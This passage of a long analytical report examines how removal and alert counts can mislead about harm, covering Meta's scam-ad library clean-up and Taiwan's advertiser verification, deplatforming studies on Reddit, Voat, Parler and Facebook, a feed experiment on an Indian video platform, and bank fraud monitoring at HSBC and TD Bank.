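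Staff deleted the ads from Facebook and Instagram as well as from the library, but the searches caught only some of the scams. If 10,000 scam ads were running in Japan and the regulators' search terms matched 1,000 of them, deleting every match would cut the search count to zero but the number of scams by only 10%. If the terms matched 9,000, deleting every match would remove 90% of the scams. Reuters gives no figure for the share they matched. The wider enforcement drive may have removed many more scams, but the searches could not measure that.

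After the clean-up, the searches were of little use as a test, because they would return nothing even if the remaining scams doubled, as long as the new ones avoided the familiar names and phrases. Campbell's Texarkana contractors similarly made their pupils' final test less useful as a measure. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, calls the search clean-up "regulatory theater". Meta staff wrote that they wanted problematic ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

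Meta then adopted the method in other places, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff compiled lists of likely search terms for each country and also changed the library.

| What Meta did | Scams that users see | Scams that a search returns |
|---|---|---|
| Staff delete scams they find with regulators' likely search terms | Fewer, among ads that match those terms | Close to none for those terms |
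| Software screens ads again when they turn up in a search | Fewer, among ads that somebody searches for | Fewer wherever anybody looks |
| Searches show only active ads by default | No change | Fewer, because ads that Meta has already blocked drop out |

The last change is defensible because active ads better reflect what users see now. But comparing new searches with old ones will show a drop even if the amount of fraud hasn't changed. Repeated screening also skews inspections. When an inspector looks at 1,000 ads, Meta's software checks them again, so they will tend to contain fewer scams than ads nobody searched for.

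### Verification in Taiwan

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and then failed to satisfy the regulators, who in 2024 extended the requirement to all advertisers. They told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

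Meta calculated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules against false advertising or banned products. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones.

Estimates of what happened next vary widely. In Meta's tests in markets with mandatory verification, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation over the past year had cut investment scam ads by 96% and identity impersonation by 94%. Yet the journalist 陳 (2025) reports that Taiwan's financial regulator counted more scam reports about Meta and Google in early 2025 than a year earlier. Police figures in Kocpc (2026) show large falls in fraud of all kinds by July 2026.

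| Who counted | What they counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Scam ads, immediately after verification began | Down by up to 29% |
| Digital ministry | Investment scam ads, over about a year | Down 96% |
| Digital ministry | Identity impersonation, over about a year | Down 94% |
| Financial regulator | Scam reports about Meta and Google, January–May 2025 against a year earlier | Up 7.1% |
| Police | Telephone and online fraud, July 2026 against August 2024 | Cases down 43%, losses down 71% |

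The 29% and the 96% can both be right. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification on scam ads in general, while the ministry measured one type of scam after a year of several interventions. The government had also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a portal for public reports and formed partnerships to detect scams. The difference in scam type alone could explain the gap. If investment scams made up 30% of all scam ads and fell by 96% while the rest stayed the same, the total would fall by about 29%.

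The rise in reports is weak evidence against the ministry, because reports also increase when people look harder for scams. Removal counts have the same weakness. Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, and Kocpc reports more than 3.1 million in 2026 alone. Meta was therefore removing about 480,000 a month in 2026, up from about 355,000 a month before. Scammers may have tried more often, or the software may have caught more of their attempts, but removal counts don't measure how many scams people saw.

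Money lost to fraud is the measure closest to the underlying harm. Less reporting is unlikely to explain the 71% fall, because the share of losses that victims report would have had to drop from, say, 50% to about 15% while the government was encouraging them to report. But the figure covers every kind of telephone and online fraud, and compares only two months. Taiwan also acted on bank accounts during its wider anti-fraud programme. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* describes a drop in suspicious accounts from a peak of 150,000 to fewer than 1,000 by mid-2025, after AI detection tools were introduced. Fraud in Taiwan probably fell a great deal, but verification probably caused only part of the decline.

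Meta also didn't comply fully. Of 1,763 violations that Taipei's city government reported in the summer of 2025, 1,686 involved ads without proper information about the advertiser, according to TVBS. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 in total that year, just over three times the $180,000 it had threatened for each ad.

### Where the blocked ads went

Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. When Taiwan's rules stopped an unverified advertiser from reaching people there, Meta's software showed the ads more often in the other countries the advertiser had selected. In March 2025, Meta staff wrote that revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that this "would go for harm as well."

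This is displacement by place, but the offender does not have to do anything. A shoplifter whom staff turn away has to decide whether to try another shop, and some go home instead. A scammer who has budgeted $1,000 a day for Taiwan, India and Brazil can leave the campaign alone while software moves Taiwan's share to the other two. That money may buy more attention there, since Horwitz found that Meta's tools suggested engagement would be cheaper in India and Brazil. When he bought ads himself, Meta's system would not let him run them in Taiwan or Singapore, but it accepted the same ads for the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil.

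According to the documents, Meta recouped much of the revenue it lost to verification, but Reuters does not give a percentage. If, for example, 80% of the blocked advertising moved to other countries and did as much harm per ad as before, a 29% reduction in Taiwan would be a net reduction of only about 6% of Taiwan's original total. Victims abroad might lose less money per scam, or be less able to afford the loss, so the net effect on people would remain uncertain even with an exact figure for advertising.

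An evaluator who used Brazil as a comparison for Taiwan would overstate the law's effect by counting the rerouted ads twice, once as a decrease in Taiwan and once as an increase in Brazil. The same error occurs when thefts move to a control store.

Meta's staff warned that advertisers who face verification in only one country "will shift their harm to other countries", according to Interaksyon's copy of the article. Notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, added that regulators in those countries would probably crack down too. Stone said he could not determine whether Zuckerberg received the notes.

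### The price of verifying everyone

If Meta verified advertisers everywhere, its software could no longer move an unverified scammer's ads to an unprotected country. Meta staff described such identity checks as "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks", and thought the company could introduce them in any country in less than six weeks. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

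Meta's staff estimated that implementation would cost about $2 billion and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of total revenue, or $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Some of the lost revenue would presumably come from honest businesses that hadn't completed verification. Managers also worried about sales of Meta's paid verification badge, which costs businesses up to $349.99 a month. Staff expected regulatory penalties over scam ads of up to $1 billion, so by their estimates waiting would cost less.

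Policy staff nevertheless planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025. Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it, and the documents contain no explanation. It chose to accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Meta knew enough about the consequences that "specification failure" may be the wrong name for this choice.

Verifying advertisers would not have stopped all scams. Consultants hired by Meta to study its Chinese business found that fake and stolen accounts were widespread, and that fraudsters used AI to produce false documents in case Meta checked. When Meta resumed verifying small Chinese agencies in 2024, half of the advertising from the newly verified ones broke its safety rules. Staff also estimated that, on top of 15 billion showings of paid scam ads, users encountered 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, such as fake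 classified ads and dating profiles.

Meta also had a team focused on China, which in the second half of 2024 cut ads for scams and other banned products from 19% of Meta's Chinese revenue to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the figure was back to about 16%. Stone says the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order it to disband. The rebound suggests that enforcement had been holding the ads down, though it does not rule out that some had moved to accounts outside China. According to one document, the rate of scams on Meta's platforms falls worldwide during China's Golden Week holiday in October. This is limited evidence that other scams do not fully replace Chinese ones, at least in the short run.

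### Meta's defence

Stone calls it "disingenuous" to suggest that the library clean-up is misleading. When staff remove a scam from the library, they also remove it from Meta's systems, and he says fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on the platform. He denies that Meta has tried to stall or weaken regulation. In his account, the company set a global baseline and aggressive targets for the countries with the most scams, and user reports of scams fell by 50% in a year. He says verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools that have more impact.

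He is right that the removals protect users. The rest of his argument about the library holds only if the searches are a fair sample of the ads on the platform, but Meta's staff had deliberately cleaned the results they expected regulators to see. The documents also support his point about verification. The China team roughly halved its measure, while verification reduced its own by at most 29%, although the two measures count different things. But Meta had disbanded the China team.

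The fall in user reports is better evidence for Meta than the empty searches. Reports can come from any country, so a worldwide total should include much of the harm that moves from Taiwan to Brazil. But reports can also fall because users stop reporting the scams they see. In 2023 staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages, and people who get no response may not bother again. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much to celebrate a fall in reports at a company that neglects so many of them. Still, a poor reporting system can keep reports low for years without making them fall. For reporting habits to explain the whole drop, users would have had to become half as likely, within a year, to report a scam. Scams seem likely to have fallen, though probably by less than half.

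### New commitments and new cases in 2026

In March 2026, Meta (2026) promised that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, and from 55% in 2024. It said verification would cover the riskiest categories and leave out low-risk businesses. Meta could meet this target without verifying any scammers. Its revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, almost all of it from ads, so the unverified 10% would be worth about $20 billion, which is more than Meta's highest estimate of its revenue from scams and banned goods. The commitment will reduce fraud only if Meta can distinguish scammers from the low-risk businesses it exempts.

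The Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a class action against Meta in Washington, D.C., in April on behalf of Facebook users there. Santa Clara County sued in May on behalf of all California residents, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Meta denies the Consumer Federation's claims and says they misrepresent its work, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer group sues Meta over alleged failure to curb scam ads*. Santa Clara's complaint cites the documents Reuters had already reported, so it is not separate evidence of how many scams there are.

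There is little measurement of these scam ads from outside Meta. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group whose reports get priority under EU law, reported pages that Meta then took down in 2025. *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (SecurityBrief New Zealand, 2026) gives the group's estimate that these pages had run 5.9 million ads. Meta says it removed 159 million scam ads that year, 92% of them before anyone reported them, which leaves about 13 million removed after a report. Debunk.org's figure is nearly half of that remainder, so the two organisations probably count differently. Both figures cover only ads that Meta took down and don't estimate how many scam ads remained.

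On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive ads had been shown billions of times in the EU, and the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Commission also found that Meta's tools for reporting scams were inadequate, which is another reason to be cautious about the fall in user reports. It suggested advertiser verification as one remedy.

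Meta rejected the findings and pointed to its 159 million removals, according to Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026). Meta can still respond before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or more than $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue. That is at least twelve times the penalties Meta's staff had expected, and roughly what universal verification might cost in its first year.

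## Automated removal of posts on social media

Large platforms screen ordinary posts much as Meta screens advertisers. Software scores each post on how likely it is to break the rules, such as those on hate speech or graphic violence. The platform removes the highest-scoring posts and sends some doubtful ones to staff. Platforms judge this work by how many posts they removed, what share of those they found before a user reported them, and prevalence, which is the share of all views that went to posts that broke the rules.

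### Three numbers and what moves them

Suppose users of a small platform write 1,000 rule-breaking posts in a month. Software removes 800 immediately, and the other 200 get five views each. If the platform has a million views in total, prevalence is 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%.

The next month users write 2,000 such posts and the software removes 1,800. Removals have more than doubled, but 200 posts still get through and prevalence remains 0.1%. In the third month users write 500 and the software removes 300, so removals fall by 83% while prevalence stays at 0.1%. A platform could present the second month as tougher enforcement and the third as better behaviour, but its users saw the same amount of rule-breaking in all three.

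The share of removed posts that a platform found before users reported them has a different weakness, because it leaves out posts the platform never removed. If software finds 950 posts and users report another 50, the share is 95%. If the platform then stops reading user reports, the share rises to 100%, but 50 more posts stay up. Meta used this kind of measure when it claimed that it removed 92% of scam ads before anyone reported them.

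Prevalence is the best of the three measures because it estimates what people see. Reviewers label a random sample of views, including views of posts that the software missed. But prevalence depends on the platform's rules. If 400 of the 1,000 rule-breaking views are of insults that the platform then decides to allow, prevalence falls from 0.1% to 0.06% even though people see the same posts. Prevalence also covers only one platform, so it falls by the same amount whether someone who posts threats stops or moves to another site.

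Outsiders cannot easily check what effect removing posts has. The EU makes the largest platforms report their moderation decisions to a public database. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) points out that the database omits the posts themselves and what users did before and after each decision, so nobody can use it to measure effects.

### Meta changes its rules

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using software to search for less serious violations and would wait for users to report them. It kept automatic searches for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. It also relaxed its rules on hateful speech, especially about immigration and gender. Meta made these changes because it was removing too many innocent posts. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes.

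After such a change, a fall in hate-speech removals could mean that users posted less hate speech, that Meta looked for less of it, or that Meta no longer counted some of it. The share of violations found before users report them also no longer measures how well the software works on minor violations, because Meta has set it to wait for a report.

Prevalence remains informative for categories whose definitions stayed roughly the same. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that violent and graphic content made up about 0.09% of views on Facebook, up from 0.06–0.07% the quarter before. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed both increases partly to a burst of such posts in March, and the increase in violent content partly to its effort to make fewer enforcement mistakes. It also reported that mistaken removals in the United States had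 fallen by about half. The increase in violent content is large in proportion but amounts to two or three extra views in every 10,000. Whether fewer mistaken removals justify it depends on how one weighs exposure to violent content against the loss of harmless posts, which prevalence does not measure.

### Reddit users who stayed after a ban

Researchers have had to look for evidence beyond the platforms' own counts, and much of it comes from Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits. Reddit's staff, not its software, decided on the bans described below. The bans are still useful evidence because users who lose a place to post face the same choice about what to do next, whether staff or software made the decision.

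In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) matched each of about 25,500 members with a similar user of related forums that stayed open. About 21% of the members of r/fatpeoplehate stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%.

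The researchers measured hate speech among those who remained by counting words typical of the two forums, such as slurs. Before the bans, members used these words far more than the users they were matched with. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown.

Some of that fall was automatic, because the earlier figures include what members posted in the banned forums. The forums they moved to provide a better test of displacement. The researchers identified more than 1,400 cases in which a subreddit received a large influx from one of the banned forums, and found no significant change in hate speech there. They warned that the bans might have moved the behaviour to other websites, and that a word list misses hate speech that uses words not on the list.

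A broader measure gives a much smaller effect. In June 2020 Reddit banned around 2,000 subreddits at once. In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 17,000 regular members of 15 of these subreddits and scored all their comments for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness and abuse. They found that 15.6% left Reddit, compared with about 2% of a comparison group, and that toxicity among the rest fell by only 4.1%. Someone who stopped using a forum's slurs but stayed just as rude would score much better on the 2015 measure and hardly any better on this one.

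Five per cent of users reacted by becoming over 70% more toxic than before, a change that is also hidden in the average. These users did not, however, attract more engagement from others.

### Facebook's vaccine policy

In December 2020, as the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived, Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about them. In February 2021 it extended the policy to vaccines in general. *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened to posts and to engagement, the total number of likes, shares, comments and other reactions.

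The researchers tracked 206 antivaccine pages and groups and 110 provaccine ones. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. For each kind, they projected the trend from the year before mid-November 2020 forward to February 2022 and compared the projection with what happened. Facebook removed about a third of the antivaccine pages and groups.

| Antivaccine venues | Posts, compared with trend | Engagement, compared with trend |
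|---|---|---|
| Pages | Down 51% | Down 27% (95% interval: down 72% to up 90%) |
| Groups | Down 68% | Up 33% (95% interval: up 5% to up 69%) |

The groups had only a third as many posts as expected, so the policy succeeded by that measure. But those posts drew a third more engagement in total than expected, or about four times as much per post. The researchers also built a simulation, which fitted the data best when they assumed that removals sent people to the remaining pages and groups without reducing their interest.

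Facebook's design made it easy to get around the removal of antivaccine content. Pages linked to one another, so followers of a deleted page could find another. Some pages and groups posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other, so copies stayed up when Facebook removed one. Such coordination fell by more than half, but new groups then reconnected some of the network. Facebook had also stopped counting angry reactions when it ranked posts in users' feeds. Angry reactions to antivaccine posts became rarer and other reactions more common, which Broniatowski and colleagues interpret as users finding a way around the change.

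Some of the interest moved to sites with looser rules. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab became about three times as common in antivaccine pages and groups. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a similar shift within Twitter, where right-wing influencers and commentators accounted for more of the content after Twitter banned related accounts.

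The projection is weak because a trend from before the vaccines existed cannot predict how much people would argue about them once governments began to offer or require them. Engagement might have doubled without the policy, in which case a rise of 33% would be a success. The provaccine groups are a partial check because interest in them should have risen for the same reason. Compared with them, the rise in antivaccine groups was no longer statistically significant, but there were only eight provaccine groups. For pages, the interval is so wide that a large reduction and a large increase are both possible. The results therefore show that the fall in posts greatly overstated whatever the policy achieved, but not that the policy failed.

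### Communities that moved

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compares two subreddits with the websites their communities moved to. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved to thedonald.win in February 2020 after Reddit stopped most members from posting. r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women or their own looks for their lack of a partner, moved to incels.co after Reddit banned it in November 2017.

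The researchers fitted one line to daily activity in the 120 days before each move and another to the 120 days after, then measured the gap between the lines on the day of the move. Daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average in the Trump community and by 73% in the incel community. The numbers of active users and newcomers also dropped.

Their counts for the whole period look rather different:

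| | Users before | Users after | Posts before | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The new incel site had an eighth as many users as r/Incels, but it had 15% more posts over four months than r/Incels had in its last four. This is consistent with the 73% drop in activity, because r/Incels had been growing quickly and the drop is measured from the high point it had reached by the ban. Some of the posts may also be spam, since the researchers excluded a few days with a lot of it when they fitted their lines. But anyone who hears that activity fell by 73% would probably not guess that the four-month total rose.

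The average user of the new sites posted far more than the average user of the old ones, mainly because the keenest users were the ones who moved. Among people with the same username on both sites, a typical member of the Trump community posted about 43% less after the move and a typical incel about 31% less. Posting fell by about three quarters among the 25% who had been most active before the move, and at least doubled among the 25% who had been least active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the move did not inflame a dedicated core. But some of the fall among the most active users must be Campbell's regression artifact.

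Among Trump supporters' posts that mentioned favourite targets such as "leftists", the share that software rated as toxic jumped by 42% of its earlier average, then slowly declined. The equivalent share among incels' posts did not change significantly.

### From Reddit to Voat

Many users banned from Reddit went to Voat, a much smaller copy with few rules, which closed in December 2020. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) compared activity in related Voat communities in the 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. After the ban of r/fatpeoplehate, posts and comments in its Voat counterpart rose from 180 to 46,750. After the ban of r/greatawakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, they rose from 3,727 to 36,051.

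The increase from 180 to 46,750 on Voat replaced about 7% of r/fatpeoplehate's earlier volume on Reddit. The subreddit had produced 1.2 million posts and comments in roughly the first five months of 2015, according to Chandrasekharan and colleagues, or about 680,000 per 90 days. Members may have gone to other sites too, and Ahmed did not track individuals, so 7% is not the total amount displaced. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, which did match users across both forums, also found that people who moved generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit.

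Ahmed also measured how often people talked about moving, which was a poor guide to whether they moved. In the fatpeoplehate community, the number of posts about moving rose from about seven to about 260 after the ban, but their share of all posts fell from 3.8% to 0.6% because the number of other posts grew even faster. Software found only 13% of the posts about moving, and four-fifths of the posts it flagged were about something else.

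Some of the harm fell on people already using Voat. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied six of its ordinary communities, for topics such as gaming and funny pictures, through four waves of Reddit bans and found that toxicity doubled. Newcomers made up 60–80% of active users in most periods, so they could change the tone even though few became central members. The researchers counted everyone who arrived after a ban as a newcomer, including people who had never used a banned forum, so they cannot attribute the whole change to the bans.

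This was malign displacement for anyone who had joined Voat to look at jokes. It also affected far fewer people than the same change would have on Reddit. Voat's community for funny posts had about 43,000 users over its entire existence, while Reddit's averaged 250,000 a month.

### The Parler shutdown

Counting posts leaves out people who only read. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using data from people who let the research company Nielsen track their computers or phones. Parler was a social network popular with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February.

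The researchers compared Parler users with similar people who used other fringe sites, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram, but hardly used Parler. They measured how much the chance of visiting a site on a given day changed in each group, and took the difference between the two changes as the effect of the shutdown.

| Change in the chance of a daily visit | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | Down 7.4 points | Down 17.6 points |
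| Other fringe sites | Up 10.9 points | Up 15.9 points |
| All fringe sites together | No significant change | No significant change |

Displacement here was roughly complete. However, the comparison group was also exposed to the change, because its members used the sites that Parler's users were moving to. If the new arrivals made those sites livelier, the comparison group may have visited more often too, and the true displacement would be larger than the estimate. The study also counted visits regardless of content, whether someone spent an evening reading vaccine conspiracy theories on Gab or messaged a relative on Telegram.

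Parler probably differs from the Reddit forums because its users had somewhere similar to go. Many fringe sites already offered similar material to a similar audience, and Amazon's decision affected only Parler. By contrast, a person who leaves Reddit for Voat gives up hundreds of other forums and most of the audience.

Parler came back with stricter rules, which had a more mixed effect than the shutdown. According to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023), posts became less toxic and linked to fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, but users shared more links to other questionable sources.

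### An experiment with the feed

Platforms can also leave posts up and change who sees them. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested this on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users, which the paper calls TipTop. From February 2023, two million randomly chosen users saw posts picked at random, while six million others kept the usual feed, personalised using their past behaviour. Kalra used software to identify toxic posts and analysed data from about 232,000 active users who had chosen Hindi. Kalra was particularly interested in attacks on India's Muslim minority.

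Feeds were assigned at random, so the results do not depend on projected trends or on finding similar users. In the first month, people with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, about 14 instead of 19, and shared 20% fewer. Sharing fell less than exposure because they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one.

They also spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 14% fewer posts. With the same mix of posts, viewing 14% fewer would have cut their exposure to toxic posts by 14%, so about half of the 27% fall in exposure came from people leaving the app sooner. In a later survey, the users who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment reported spending more time on other platforms, so some of that exposure may have moved there.

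The average also combines opposite effects. The 20% of users who had previously seen the most toxic content saw 49% less of it. The 20% who had seen the least saw about three more toxic posts a month than their usual ten, because a random feed is more toxic than the one they had been getting. They did not share more as a result.

People with the random feed searched more, which suggests that some were looking for what the feed no longer offered. But searches accounted for only 0.01% of the posts people viewed, so they made little difference to the totals. Kalra also surveyed more than 8,000 users and found no difference in political attitudes between those with the random feed and those without it, with enough precision to rule out a shift of five percentage points. Kalra concludes that users' tastes are largely fixed, and estimates from a model that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces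 toxic sharing by only 0.16%.

### Less reach, or a more committed core

One reading of this evidence is that removal works by shrinking the audience. Most people do not follow a banned forum to its new site, and those who do tend to post less. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports that overall online attention to individual influencers also fell after platforms banned them.

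The other interpretation is that removal gathers the most committed people on sites where nobody moderates them. The Trump supporters' site became more toxic at first, and *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an earlier analysis in which users banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab.

These readings are compatible because they describe different people. In a hypothetical forum with 1,000 casual readers and 50 devoted members, the casual readers drift off after a ban, and the 50 set up their own site, where they hear only each other. The audience has shrunk by about 95%, so the ban has prevented most of the harm caused by many people reading abuse. But it may have done nothing to reduce the risk that one of the 50 will attack somebody, or may have increased it.

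For the first kind of harm, the evidence favours bans on large platforms, as long as the alternatives are much smaller. Parler shows that a ban achieves little when the alternatives are not much smaller. There is little evidence about the second kind. All of these researchers measured posts, visits or reactions. None measured offline violence or harassment, and a more toxic vocabulary is at best a warning sign of either.

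### Demand, ranking and events offline

The causes of harmful posts include the wish to write and read them, the software that decides who sees them, and conflicts outside the platform that make people angry or afraid.

Platforms have almost no control over conflicts elsewhere, which can affect the number of violations much more than moderation does. In October 2020, at most 0.25% of the phone users in Nielsen's panel visited Parler on a given day. The figure reached 1.5% after the US presidential election and 3.5% after the attack on the Capitol. Violations could therefore have risen after a platform tightened its rules that autumn, even if the new rules worked well, or fallen after a change the following spring that had no effect.

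Demand is harder to classify. Removal did not seem to reduce it on Facebook, and a different feed did not change attitudes in India. But much of the demand on Reddit was apparently weak, since many members of the banned forums gave up when the next forum was less convenient. Easy opportunity was part of the cause for them, as it is for some shoplifters.

Ranking is the cause that platforms control most directly. When TipTop showed people random posts instead of matching posts to their tastes, the users who had been seeing the most toxic posts saw half as many. Random posts are a crude remedy, though, because users who had been seeing few toxic posts then saw more. Kalra's simulations suggest that mixing personalized and varied posts could reduce the spread of toxic content with less risk of losing users.

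Kalra expects platforms not to make such changes voluntarily because users would spend less time on the platform. If TipTop, which has 200 million users, had given everyone the random feed, it would have lost an estimated four million rupees (less than $50,000) in advertising revenue in the first month. That estimate covers only the advertisements people would have seen in that month, and a platform whose users spend a third less time on it stands to lose more.

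## Fraud alerts in banks

Banks score payments much as platforms score posts. Software estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent and raises an alert if the estimate is high enough. Most alerts are false and every alert costs money to check, so banks want fewer of them. They also want less fraud, but a fall in alerts is poor evidence that fraud has fallen.

### From score to alert

A machine-learning monitor learns from past payments that investigators or customers have labelled fraudulent or genuine. A typical system then treats each new payment as follows:

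1. The software collects facts about the payment, such as the amount, the device, the time of day and whether the customer has paid this account before.
2. A model turns these facts into a score, for example 0.03 for an estimated 3% chance of fraud.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the payment goes through.
4. If the score is above it, the software raises an alert. The bank may block the payment, ask the customer to confirm it or pass it to an investigator.
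5. The investigator's verdict becomes a label for training the next version of the model. A fraud that nobody notices goes into the training data as a genuine payment.

The threshold a bank chooses depends on who pays for fraud. Suppose a check costs c and always stops a fraud, the payment is worth L, and the bank would bear a share s of the loss. Checking a payment with a probability p of fraud is worth the cost if p × s × L is greater than c, so the threshold should be c/(sL). For a £1,000 payment and a £10 check, that is 1% if the bank bears the whole loss and 2% if it bears half. If the bank bears none of the loss, no score justifies the check on financial grounds.

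### What a fall in alerts can mean

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a month, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its monitor raises 1,000 alerts and catches 80 of the frauds. The table shows four ways the next month could differ.

| | Frauds | Alerts | Frauds caught | False alarms | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 20 |
| Better model | 100 | 500 | 80 | 420 | 20 |
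| Higher threshold | 100 | 500 | 60 | 440 | 40 |
| Half of payments left unmonitored | 100 | 500 | 40 | 460 | 60 |
| Half as much fraud | 50 | 960 | 40 | 920 | 10 |

Alerts halve in three of these cases, and in two of them the bank misses more fraud than before. When fraud halves, alerts fall by only 4%, because nearly all of them were false alarms about genuine payments, which customers make as often as before. A bank that reports a steep fall in alerts has therefore almost certainly changed its monitoring, whether or not fraud also fell.

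Accuracy is no better as a measure. A monitor that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9% of these payments.

The bank can count its false alarms because investigators look at every alert, but it learns about missed frauds only when somebody complains. Checking a random sample of the payments without an alert hardly helps. With the higher threshold, there are 40 frauds among those 99,500 payments, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Victims of payment fraud tend to complain eventually, but money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from, usually has no victim who would notice the transfer.

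### Fewer alerts and more crime found at HSBC

HSBC used to look for money laundering with fixed rules, which flagged many innocent transactions. It then developed a machine-learning system with Google and piloted it in 2021. May (2023), one of the bank's heads of financial crime, reports in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC* that the new system raised 60% fewer alerts and identified twice as much suspicious activity in commercial banking and almost four times as much in retail banking.

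HSBC seems to have got a better model. Raising the threshold on the same scores only removes alerts, including some correct ones, so it could not have produced this result. If the system found two to four times as much with 40% of the alerts, each alert was five to ten times as likely to lead to something.

The figures also suggest that, if the amount of laundering stayed the same, the old rules had caught at most about a quarter of it in retail banking. The large number of alerts in those years would have made the bank's monitoring look more effective than it was.

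HSBC compared the 12 months after the launch with the 12 months before, adjusted for seasonal effects and left out the first month, when the new system was working through a backlog. This comparison cannot rule out a rise in laundering, though a fourfold rise in a year seems unlikely. Investigators also had fewer alerts and more time for each, so they may have found more in the same material. Neither May nor HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* gives the number of cases behind the percentages, and HSBC helped build the product, which Google now sells. However, the bank was still using it in October 2025, when an HSBC executive told AML Intelligence (2025) that it was the core detection platform for all of the bank's transactional banking.

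More crime found is still a measure of detection, and a launderer whose account HSBC closes can open one at another bank.

### Transactions that TD Bank never monitored

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to commit money laundering and to breaking the law that requires banks to guard against it. It agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

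TD Bank did not monitor 92% of its transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. The bank had decided to leave out whole types of payment. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks’ Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) lists most cheques and domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries most American direct debits and wages. The bank considered the ACH transfers low risk, according to Bradley's *$3B TD Bank AML Settlement Is A Wake-Up Call For All Banks* (2024). But an unmonitored type of payment produces no alerts, so a bank that judges risk by its alerts will continue to consider it safe.

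Decisions by people at TD, not AI, caused the bank's failure. They chose what to monitor, left the monitoring scenarios largely unchanged and held down spending under what they called a "flat cost paradigm". The case shows that a bank can have few alerts while suspicious money passes through it. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, found that TD had failed to report suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. A bank with an excellent model could make the same mistake if it applied the model to only 8% of its payments.

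### Chip cards and remote purchases

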